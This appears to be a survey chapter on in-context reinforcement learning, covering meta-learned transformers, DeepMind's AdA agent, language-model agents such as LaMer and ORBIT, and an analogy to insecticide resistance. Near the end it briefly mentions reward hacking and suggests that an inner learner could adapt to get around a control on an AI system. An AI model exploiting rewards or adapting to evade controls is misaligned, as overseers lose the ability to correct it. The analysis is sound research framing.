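- **A new combination of familiar parts.** Each part occurred in training, but not together, like a new pairing of key square and door square in Dark Key-to-Door.
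- **A new kind of task.** Success needs a rule or skill that no training task required. Marks's proposed test, in which a learner trained on Dark Room has to collect keys and unlock boxes, is an example.

The boundaries are blurry, because almost any task combines familiar parts if the parts are small enough. A useful test is whether the strategy that worked in training would still work. Wang, Chandra and Zhang count the bandit with swapped arms as a task outside the training distribution, but the old method still works there. The old method no longer fits when linked arms become independent, even though that change looks smaller.

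In all three cases, the task stays the same throughout the test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out that success on held-out tasks does not show whether an agent can recover when a task changes partway through.

### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training tasks and recorded what kind of learner emerged. The tasks were supervised. The network saw a series of images, each followed by its correct label, and had to predict the label of the next image.

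They generated the tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task k, they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and changed every image x and label y to

(x, y) → (A⁽ᵏ⁾x, ρ⁽ᵏ⁾(y)).

The matrix scrambles the pixels, so a 3 no longer looks like a 3, and its label might now be 8. Knowing what digits look like therefore doesn't directly help. But the matrix scrambles every image in a task the same way, so similar images stay roughly similar, and a learner can still label a new image by comparing it with earlier ones.

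Kirsch and colleagues compared accuracy at the start and end of each sequence, and found three stages as they increased the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer was accurate from the first image and did not improve. This is possible because the way an image is scrambled can reveal the task, and the weights can store that task's labels. With more tasks, accuracy rose within a sequence, but only on training tasks, so the transformer was using the examples to identify which of those tasks it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, accuracy also rose on new tasks, including some made from a different set of images.

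The second stage is inference about a known task and the third a general learning algorithm, and only the held-out tasks distinguish them.

The next table shows how accurately networks trained on scrambled digits labelled the 100th image of a new task after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent, with one update per example.

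| Images in the new task | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| House numbers in street photographs | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The transformer learned about clothing as well as one trained on scrambled clothing. Photographs remained difficult, but accuracy on those of animals and vehicles rose to about 45 per cent when a network already trained on photographs processed the images first. A general learner can therefore still benefit from prior knowledge.

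The LSTM's poor results led Kirsch and colleagues to examine memory size. They define a network's state as everything it can carry forward from earlier examples. In an LSTM, this is a fixed number of activations, while a transformer's state grows with the number of layers and the length of the sequence. When they varied the state size of several architectures, networks with equally large states learned about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights. This makes sense because everything a network learns about the current task has to fit into its state.

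Variety also makes outer training harder. The loss typically stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, and then dropped sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, so some networks trained on very many tasks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau. It disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues kept the order of the labels fixed in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. The network still learned even when a large share of the batch had the fixed order.

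These experiments tested new tasks drawn from the training distribution and, with the new image collections, tasks less like those used in training. But every task still required choosing one of ten labels, and the network always received the correct answer afterwards, which reinforcement learning does not provide.

### A world with 10⁴⁰ tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind applied the same idea to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. They trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) with the basic method of RL². They call a single run a trial and the whole interaction an episode, which reverses the usage here.

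AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees through a small first-person image. A task combines a landscape, a goal such as holding a black cube, and up to several production rules. A production rule replaces the objects involved with others when a certain condition holds. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent receives a description of the goal, but the task may hide some or all of the rules, which the agent then has to discover by experiment.

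To generate a task, the designers' program picks a goal and adds one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to produce the objects it needs. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead ends, which are rules that can destroy a necessary object and make the task impossible until the next episode. The agent learns from the dead ends not to combine objects indiscriminately. The system can generate at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

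An episode lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and the agent earns reward while the goal is satisfied. In training, each trial has one to six episodes, and the landscape and objects reset after each one.

AdA uses Transformer-XL for memory, a transformer that keeps activations from earlier steps so that later steps can use them. It stores 300 steps in each of six layers. Each stored activation contains information from further back, so in principle the memory reaches back 1,800 steps, or at least six full episodes. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention over its past activations removed most of the difference. This fits the finding that the size of the state matters more than the number of weights.

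### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so Bauer and colleagues tested two ways of selecting them. One method runs AdA and an agent that does nothing ten times each on a task. It accepts the task only if the inactive agent scores low, AdA does not already succeed too often, and AdA's scores vary.

The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 most useful tasks found so far, scoring each by the average size of the agent's temporal-difference error. The error is small on easy tasks, because the agent predicts its rewards well, and on tasks the agent never solves, because it predicts no reward and receives none. Large errors tend to come from tasks where the agent succeeds some of the time.

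The method uses only the error from the last episode of a trial. Errors in early episodes may reflect exploration, but if the agent still misjudges its rewards at the end, it probably has not mastered the task. A new task enters the archive if its score is higher than the lowest score already there.

Agents trained with either method did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks. Prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many episodes to adapt. The selected tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, although neither method measures complexity.

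Large models also needed to learn from a smaller trained model at first. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when trained from scratch, but better when, for the first four billion steps, it also learned to match the actions of an already trained small model. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and the whole process took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors.

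### Adapting within minutes

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks whose goals, rules and landscapes were absent from training. They scored the last episode of each trial relative to the reward earned by a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA's score rose with more episodes on more than 80 per cent of the tasks. It kept improving with 8 and 13 episodes, although it had trained with at most 6.

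The AdA team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand to test particular abilities. In one of them, AdA has to hold a black cube that does not exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two episodes, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes destroys the objects it needs. With more episodes, it finds the right combination and then carries it out faster each time. After eight episodes, it does nearly as well as the version with further training.

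One hundred people played the same 30 tasks after practising on 23 others. Each player was given only one episode count per task, because people cannot forget a task and start again. Median scores rose about as steeply for AdA as for the human players, but the scores are harder to compare than the rates of increase because players complained of delays in the controls. The result concerns only the speed of learning on a new task, and not the prior training, which for AdA amounts to more than a century of play at 30 frames per second.

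AdA receives the number of remaining episodes as an input, but its first-episode score was the same whether one or eight episodes lay ahead. A learner that used the extra episodes might accept a lower score at first to explore more. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may not be useful in XLand, or that training discouraged it because the outer objective counts the reward from every episode and discounts later ones.

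### What AdA could not learn

On a few of the 30 tasks, people succeeded and AdA did not. In "Spacer tool", two objects have to end up close together, but lifting them or touching them with the body destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object. Tasks that require using an object as a tool this way are extremely rare in XLand.

In the related task "Transform to transport", the player has to change an object into something safe to carry, move it, and change it back. For both tasks, Bauer and colleagues filled AdA's memory with a successful human demonstration before it acted. AdA still failed, as did the version with further training. They suggest that these tasks may be too different from the training tasks.

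Training also left AdA with biases. Two tasks were identical except that one required taking the left path to a black cube and the other required taking the right path to a yellow cube. AdA did better on the first, apparently because it had come to favor either black cubes or the left side. A demonstration corrected this. Evidence in the context could therefore override a preference between two things AdA could already do, but, as "Spacer tool" showed, it could not supply a missing skill.

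All of AdA's tasks use the same four shapes, three colours and handful of relations, such as "near" and "touching". The generated tests are therefore new samples that often combine these familiar parts in new ways. The hand-written tasks differ more from the training tasks, and "Spacer tool" comes closest to a new kind of task.

### More tasks, more memory, larger models

Bauer and colleagues also compared agents trained on two collections of tasks, where each task combined a landscape with a game (a goal and its rules). The smaller collection had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger collection scored higher on new tasks, particularly on tasks where scores were low. The advantage was greater for the larger of two models, which suggests that large models overfit a small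 collection more easily.

The total number of tasks may not be the main reason the larger collection helped. Training in this comparison lasted 25 billion steps, and the program ran each accepted task 30 times for at least 75 steps, so no agent can have trained on more than about 11 million tasks. Agents came nowhere near exhausting either collection, but they met the same landscapes and games repeatedly. The larger collection probably helped because its landscapes and games were more varied.

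Task complexity mattered too. When every task took place in the same empty room, models with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. When the tasks used many landscapes, performance kept improving with model size up to at least 75 million parameters. The two groups of models had different teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity.

Larger models and longer memories helped most when the agent had many episodes to adapt. But for a fixed amount of computation, the best model had only about 57 million transformer parameters, because larger models could not train for as many steps.

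The length of the training trials also limited how long AdA kept learning. When trained on trials of up to six episodes, it stopped improving after 13 episodes. Training on trials of up to 24 episodes with a longer memory let it adapt for more than half an hour. A longer memory alone did not help, because training had not taught the agent to use it.

### Large task collections since 2025

Newer systems train on broader collections, but none of those described here has clearly learned a new kind of task from reward alone.

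One approach is to generate tasks without any recognisable theme. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), a system called OmniRL trained on a vast number of decision problems with random transitions and rewards, but it works only with discrete states and actions. *ICR-RL* instead uses a general-purpose regression model that has never trained on reinforcement learning. The method's designers turn the task into a regression problem, so the network makes predictions from examples and the designers supply the reinforcement-learning part.

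Another approach is to collect existing tasks from many fields. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. The training data contain about 710 million steps, recorded from expert agents with varying amounts of random noise added to their actions.

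On the training tasks, Polubarov and colleagues' model started with an empty context and improved in most domains. In four domains it was close to expert level in the first episode, which shows how much it had already learned about these tasks. They also tested the model on 46 held-out tasks, giving it 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations for each. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, it scored 102 in driving, 100 on a set of control problems, and 92 and 78 in two domains concerned with buildings and energy.

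These are good results on new tasks, but the demonstrations had already shown the model what to do, and the held-out tasks come from the ten training domains. The model has a separate input and output network for each group of tasks with the same observations and actions, so it could not take in a task with a new format. Training also shuffles the steps in the context, which teaches the model to ignore their order, although the order would matter if a task changed.

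A language model has come closest to adapting to a new kind of task. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each trial had three episodes, and the outer reward was the number of successes. They then tested the model on two games not included in this training, navigating an unknown maze and playing the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and clearly outperformed the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger versions gained more.

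Lin and colleagues tested the model on different games because it might have memorised the ones it trained on. One test game, Mastermind, is similar to Wordle, one of the five training games, since in both the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. None of the five is as similar to the other test game, the maze. Besides reward, the model also receives information about its surroundings in the maze and clues about the code in Mastermind. A language model's training text probably already included descriptions of both games. A game with invented rules, in which reward was the only clue to what worked, would be a stricter test.

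## Language-model agents that explore and learn within their context

A large language model's weights stay fixed during use, and its context can hold a long record of what it has tried, so it has the basic parts of an inner learner. But developers usually train language models to predict text and then to complete tasks one at a time, rather than to improve over repeated attempts at the same task. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn from trial and error anyway, and in particular about whether their improvement depends much on reward.

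### Examples and rewards

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes in-context reinforcement learning from in-weights learning, where a model learned the right answer during training, and from in-context learning, where it works out the answer from a few examples in its prompt.

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort customers' messages into 77 categories. A labelled example gives the model a message's correct category, which rules out the other 76. When the model learns from rewards instead, it guesses a category and finds out only whether it was right, so a wrong guess rules out just one. The model's guesses also limit what it can learn. If it never tries the category "declined transfer", no reward will show it which messages belong there. A model that learns well from examples may therefore learn badly from rewards.

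### Early failures to explore

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested language models on multi-armed bandits in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. The results were mostly negative, and the models learned effectively only with a special prompting strategy. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* that this strategy does not carry over to more complex problems.

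Monea and colleagues used five classification tasks, including the bank messages, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. In the simplest version, the context contained every earlier message, the model's guess and a sentence of feedback on whether the guess was right. The models soon gave the same few answers to everything, and in most cases they ended up less accurate than with an empty context. The researchers found that this happened because the models hardly explored, even when their answers were sampled at random, and had trouble using the record of their wrong guesses.

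The remedy was to build a new context for every message from a random tenth of the earlier interactions, leaving out any with a wrong guess. Because the context kept changing, the guesses varied more. Llama's accuracy on the bank messages rose from 17.2 to 66.0 per cent.

However, much of the reinforcement learning happens outside the model. A separate program discards the failures, so the model sees only correct examples and can learn from them as it would from any other examples. The reward still matters because it determines which examples the model sees. Monea and colleagues also tested the model with arbitrary numbers in place of the category names, so the labels gave no hints. On a task with 150 categories, Llama improved from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent with rewards but did not improve without them.

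### "Reward Is Enough"

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, kept the failures in the context and relied on the model to learn from them. Their prompt contains the task, all the model's earlier answers that fit in the context, a number labelled "Reward" after each answer, and an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between giving an answer unlike any earlier one and giving the best possible answer based on those with the highest rewards. In another, the model chooses which of the two to do.

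One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 both answered the problems and supplied the rewards, by rating after each step how likely it was that the remaining numbers could still make 24. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved within 50 attempts, except for the single answer, which had one attempt.

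| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single answer with step-by-step reasoning | 6% |
| Reflexion (the model writes notes on its mistakes) | 44% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Independent attempts, best one counted | 49% |
| Rewards in context, model chooses when to explore | 84% |
| Rewards in context, alternating instructions | 90% |

In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments where the reward comes from the environment, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20 per cent better with this method than with the alternatives. In a creative-writing task, an automatic judge preferred the texts it produced with this method to Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time and to Self-Refine's 86 per cent.

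The results in mathematics are less clear. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the reward method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.5 to 46.7 per cent, but Self-Refine reached 43.3 per cent without any numerical reward. With the model in thinking mode, Self-Refine did slightly better than the reward method (83.3 against 80.0 per cent).

Song and colleagues call their argument a "duck test". They argue that if answers improve as the context grows, and get worse when the rewards are missing or the context is short, the process behaves like reinforcement learning and should be called that.

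### Learning or retrying

A simpler explanation is that the model merely retries. In the Game of 24, a problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts is right, so the score can rise even if the model learns nothing.

Retrying alone does not explain the whole result, because independent attempts solved only 49 per cent of the problems. If every problem had the same 6 per cent chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95 per cent of them. The actual figure is much lower, which means the model kept failing on the same problems. A list of earlier answers could help just by stopping the model from repeating them, whatever the rewards were.

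Song and colleagues tested this by asking the model for a different answer every time and leaving out the rewards. The best answers found this way were significantly worse than with the full method. The comparison is imperfect because this version also left out the requests for the model's best answer. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced its own rewards, so the gain there came from its judgement of its own answers and not from learning from an environment.

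The improvement in another of their tests is harder to explain as retrying. The model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training, so it could not know the right text. Overlap with the real abstracts kept rising over 200 attempts, while with independent attempts or Reflexion it soon levelled off. But the score measures how much of the real abstract appears in the answer, which tends to favour longer answers, so the model may have learned little more than to include more material.

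In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their earlier attempts with true, random, flipped or no rewards. Flipping turns the highest reward into the lowest and vice versa, so an agent that learns from reward should get worse. On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts by almost the same amount in all four conditions. Even with flipped rewards, it did clearly better than with an empty context.

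They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. True rewards gave the best result in only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards. In the remaining 213, it did not improve.

This count probably understates the effect of reward, because ties counted against it. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would rank best by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases with an improvement. The actual share was under a tenth, which suggests many ties, such as problems that a model solved every time under all conditions.

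Kwon and colleagues also tested more directly how the model uses its record. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem and measured how often its new programs had the same structure as the worst or the best of them.

| What the context contains | Copies of the worst program | Copies of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
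| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this program placed near the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The rewards push the model in the right direction, but only weakly. Showing the worst program with its true low reward does not cancel the effect of showing it. An explicit instruction not to repeat earlier failures hardly helped either. Recording a penalty in the context may therefore do little to stop a model from repeating the penalized behavior.

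These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments, where networks without the reward input performed at chance. In a bandit, reward is the only evidence about which action is good. In ScienceWorld, the record also includes what happened after each action, so a model can learn a lot even when the rewards are missing or wrong. The programming results are stronger evidence against the idea that models learn from reward, because there the record contains only the programs and their scores. But a model can often estimate a program's quality from its code, and may rely on that estimate more than on the score.

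Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained for in-context reinforcement learning. Two recent projects have trained language models to do this.

### LaMer

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind RL² to a language model. In its framework, LaMer, a trial consists of up to three episodes on the same task, each from the same starting state, and ends at the first success. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The record of the attempt and the reflection both stay in the context.

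The return that outer training assigns to an action at step t of episode n is

G = gₙ,ₜ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …,

where gₙ,ₜ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode, gₙ₊₁ is the discounted reward of the next episode, and γ is a discount factor between episodes. As with discounting in RL², a low γ weakens the incentive to explore. Jiang and colleagues usually set it to 0.6.

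Outer training also rewards each reflection according to the result of the next episode, so the model learns to write reflections that help it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each of several environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board with three mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with prompting methods and with four ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms given the same number of training episodes. GiGPO, which is designed for agents that act over many steps, was the strongest of the four. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

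| Method | Sokoban: first / within three | Minesweeper: first / within three | Webshop: first / within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, without training | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

LaMer's success rate within three attempts was higher than GiGPO's by about 12 percentage points in Sokoban, 19 in Minesweeper and 14 in Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for Minesweeper and Webshop.) On the first attempt, LaMer did worse than GiGPO in the two environments with hidden information, as one would expect from an agent that explores first.

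In this comparison, GiGPO had no memory of earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer at test time, its results rose to 47.9 per cent in Sokoban and 60.4 per cent in Minesweeper, and fell slightly in Webshop. Memory alone therefore accounts for roughly a third of LaMer's advantage in Sokoban and a quarter in Minesweeper.

Retrying may account for some of the rest. An agent that varies its attempts will solve more tasks in three tries even if it learns nothing from its failures, and LaMer's attempts varied more than the ordinarily trained agent's. But what the agent remembers also matters. LaMer solved 56.4 per cent of the Sokoban tasks when its memory contained only reflections, but 34.8 per cent, fewer than GiGPO, when it contained only the record of past attempts. Wiping the trained agent's memory between attempts would show how much of the improvement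 comes from learning.

Both agents did worse when the games had more boxes or mines. LaMer was still 10 points ahead at the hardest level of Sokoban, but its lead in Minesweeper had shrunk to 5.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four types of chore and held out two: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and putting away two objects. LaMer succeeded in 81.0 per cent of the cooling tasks, against 58.1 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50.2 per cent of the two-object tasks, against 36.0 per cent. The held-out chores closely resemble the training chores, which included heating and cleaning objects. On cleaning, LaMer's lead was just as large as on cooling. The results show a better agent for a family of similar chores, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

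### ORBIT

Lin and colleagues tested transfer more strictly. They trained the model on five games and evaluated it on two others, a maze and Mastermind. Their framework, ORBIT, has no separate reflection step. It keeps the complete record of all three episodes in the context and gives the model a general instruction to use what it learned earlier. Unlike LaMer, ORBIT continues after a success, so the model also benefits from remembering what worked.

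To raise the number of successes per trial, outer training runs four trials of each task and compares each one with the average:

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = R⁽ᵏ⁾ − (R⁽¹⁾ + R⁽²⁾ + R⁽³⁾ + R⁽⁴⁾)/4,

where R⁽ᵏ⁾ is the number of successes in trial k. If A is positive, the actions in that trial become more likely. Suppose the four trials have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. The last one gets an advantage of 1, and this applies to all its actions, including those in a failed first episode. A failed search that made the later successes possible therefore gets the same credit as the successes themselves.

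The main comparison used Qwen3-8B. The baseline was the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, with a reward for success in a single episode. The table shows success rates in the third episode on the two unseen games.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

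ORBIT's success rate rose from each episode to the next in both games. This is better evidence of learning than success within three attempts, because an agent that just retries has the same chance in the third episode as in the first. In Mastermind, an episode allowed only three guesses, so clues from earlier episodes were especially valuable.

ORBIT works without the written reflections that LaMer needed in Sokoban, possibly because Lin and colleagues let ORBIT's model think before each move, while Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer's with its thinking mode switched off. In one maze, ORBIT's model recalled in its thoughts which routes had failed in the first two episodes, chose another and reached the goal. LaMer's separate reflection step may have given its model a chance to recall what had failed and try something else.

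To compare models of different sizes, Lin and colleagues picked the version of each model with the best third-episode results during training, which makes all the results look somewhat better. They did not change the rewards or the success messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned from success and failure or from the other clues in both games.

### Does ordinary agent training have the same effect?

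LaMer and ORBIT deliberately train models to learn within their context. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models as agents that write software, search the web or operate other programs. This ordinary agentic training seems to meet the three conditions that Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed: a memory that includes recent actions and rewards, weights trained by reward, and many related tasks. It might therefore produce inner learners without anyone intending it.

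The best argument for this is that a single long episode can contain many attempts. Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else, and outer training rewards it if the final version works. An early experiment that reveals the cause of the error contributes to that reward even if it repairs nothing. RL² creates the same incentive, although here the developers count the whole process as one episode. Programs and their faults also differ from task to task, so the weights cannot store every solution.

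Lin and colleagues' baseline offers some support. Ordinary reinforcement learning on five games doubled third-episode success in the unseen maze, a gain about 70 per cent as large as ORBIT's. After failing in the first episode, this model visited an average of 4.1 new states in the second, compared with 1.6 before the training and 4.7 for ORBIT. So most of the increase in exploration came without any reward for learning across episodes.

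In Mastermind, by contrast, ordinary training lowered third-episode success from 27 to 21 per cent, although the training games included Wordle, which is similar. The model had ten guesses in Wordle and could use its clues within one episode, whereas in Mastermind it had to carry them over to the next. Ordinary training probably taught the model to use evidence only from as far back as helped it earn reward. An agent trained this way may learn well during a long task but fail to apply a lesson from the previous task, even when the record is still in its context.

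Agentic training may fall short in two other ways. The memory condition requires the agent to receive its reward as an input, but in ordinary training the final score often goes only to the algorithm that changes the weights. In programming, error messages and test results can replace the reward, but many other tasks have no substitute. The tasks must also require the agent to find out something it isn't told. If the instructions contain everything it needs, outer training can improve its skills without making it a better learner.

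Reinforcement learning can also reduce exploration. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, it made the agent's attempts less varied than before training. LaMer kept more of the variety but took about twice as long to train, because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer independent episodes.

Kwon and colleagues' results are further evidence against this. Their six models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, commercial models of a kind that usually goes through extensive reinforcement learning, and each of these three was sensitive to the true rewards on at most 2 of 30 problems in either set. However, these were short programming problems, and the models could not run a program and investigate its errors.

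After ORBIT training, Lin and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model performed about as well on the two games as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They present this as a success, but it also means that GPT-5.2 reached about the same level without that training. The comparison uses average success rates, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 learned across episodes or played well from the start.

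Ordinary agentic training therefore probably strengthens learning within a task that gives clear feedback. There is much less evidence that it produces a general ability to learn from reward, and the direct comparisons come from small models and simple games. Whether it does matters for safety as well as performance, because a model that learns from reward within its context could also learn to exploit a badly designed reward (reward hacking).

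### A measurement that would decide

Lin and colleagues tested a model on unseen games before and after training, but did not manipulate the rewards. Kwon and colleagues did, but they used familiar programming problems and did not compare models before and after agentic training. Combining the two designs would give a much clearer answer.

The tasks would need invented rules, with reward as the only clue to which actions are good. The researchers would run several episodes per task with true rewards and again with rewards assigned at random. The effect of reward on a model is then

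L = S(true rewards) − S(random rewards),

where S is the success rate in the last episode. Both conditions include the same number of attempts, so the benefit of retrying largely cancels out. The remaining question is whether L is larger after agentic training than before. If L is large in both versions, the ability came from earlier training, probably on text. If it is close to zero in both, the model's improvement on other tasks has a different source. Only an increase would show that agentic training produced or strengthened an inner learner that uses reward.

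Flipping the rewards would make the test stricter. Suppose a task offers four actions with meaningless names, and only one of them works. An agent that learns from reward should choose that action almost every time with true rewards and almost never with flipped ones, while an agent that ignores reward should choose it about 25 per cent of the time in both conditions. Tasks with several steps would have to come next, because a rule such as "repeat what was rewarded" is enough to solve this one.

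The measurement requires a version of the model from before its agentic training. Outside researchers can run it on open models whose developers have released versions from before and after that training, but only the developer can run it on most commercial models.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) proposes a test of whether what a model learns also helps with other tasks. One model reads the record of another model's attempts at a batch of training tasks and rewrites that model's instructions. The second model then works with the new instructions, and the process repeats. Performance on separate validation tasks from the same class can show whether the instructions contain general lessons or only solutions to the training tasks. The learning is easier to inspect than in LaMer or ORBIT because it is written down. However, the first model does not choose the actions,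 so the test measures how well it learns from another model's experience.

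## Adapting over generations and adapting within a lifetime: the case of pests

An insecticide can lose its effect because insects that happen to withstand it leave more offspring, so each generation is harder to kill than the last, or because individual insects learn to avoid it. Inherited resistance doesn't require any insect to learn, though both failures may look the same to the person spraying. A control on an AI system could likewise fail because further outer training changes the weights, or because an inner learner adjusts to the control while its weights stay frozen.

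### Resistance without learning

Suppose one bacterium in a million carries a gene that protects it from an antibiotic. Each round of treatment kills 90 per cent of the ordinary bacteria but only 10 per cent of the carriers, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. If p is the carriers' share before a round and p′ their share after it, then

p′/(1 − p′) = (0.9/0.1) × p/(1 − p).

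The ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises ninefold each round. After three rounds, fewer than one in a thousand bacteria are carriers, but after six about 35 per cent are, and after seven about 83 per cent. The population has adapted, although no individual bacterium has changed its behaviour.

Insecticide resistance works in a similar way. *Standardised bioassays reveal that mosquitoes learn to avoid compounds used in chemical vector control* (Sougoufara, Yorkston-Dives and colleagues, 2022) lists several inherited defences. Some mosquitoes have mutations in the protein the insecticide targets, some produce more of the enzymes that break it down, and some have a thicker outer layer that lets less of it in. Mosquitoes can also have an innate tendency to move away from treated surfaces, so avoidance alone does not prove learning. Testing mosquitoes that have never been exposed to the insecticide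 helps distinguish innate from learned avoidance, because innate avoidance should appear at the first encounter.

### Bait shyness and slow poisons

A rat that eats a little of a fast-acting poison and survives will often refuse the same bait afterwards, a response called bait shyness. One bad experience changes the rat's behaviour without changing its genes.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested what rats connect with a bad experience. Their rats drank flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Some then became ill, and others received electric shocks to their feet. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while the shocked rats avoided the lights and clicks but not the flavour. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know without experience, treats this as a classic case of a predisposition to learn some associations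 more easily than others. Mery (2003) writes in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* that the finding conflicted with the idea that all learning follows one general process.

Rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, but slow-acting baits take even longer to make them ill. Warfarin and similar poisons stop blood from clotting, and a rat usually dies several days after it starts eating the bait. By the time it feels ill, it has eaten many meals, so it has little reason to suspect the bait.

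Natural selection can work despite the delay because no rat has to identify the cause. Some rats had a variant of the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and they survived and bred. Resistant populations had appeared in Britain by about 1960, roughly a decade after warfarin came into use.

### One exposure to an insecticide

Sougoufara and colleagues tested whether mosquitoes learn in a similar way from an insecticide that fails to kill them. They used females from non-resistant laboratory strains of two species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex quinquefasciatus*, and five common insecticides from three chemical classes.

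They put the females into tubes lined with paper lightly treated with insecticide for 10 to 15 minutes. The dose was low enough for most to recover within a day, though about 30 per cent died. A stronger dose might have left only a few unusually resistant survivors, whose later behaviour would have provided little evidence about learning. A comparison group spent the same time in tubes with only the insecticide's carrier oil.

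The researchers gave the females a day to recover, then released them 100 at a time into a tunnel overnight. A live rat was at the far end, behind a net with nine small holes. The net was treated with either the same insecticide or only oil. The table gives averages over the five insecticides.

| Species and earlier experience | Fed, untreated net | Fed, treated net | Survived, treated net |
|---|---|---|---|
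| *Aedes*, no exposure | 69.1% | 57.7% | 11.5% |
| *Aedes*, one exposure | 72.6% | 15.4% | 38.3% |
| *Culex*, no exposure | 77.2% | 54.4% | 12.9% |
| *Culex*, one exposure | 69.4% | 12.1% | 32.1% |

The results with untreated nets show that the exposed females were generally still able and willing to feed. They mostly stayed away only when the net carried the insecticide.

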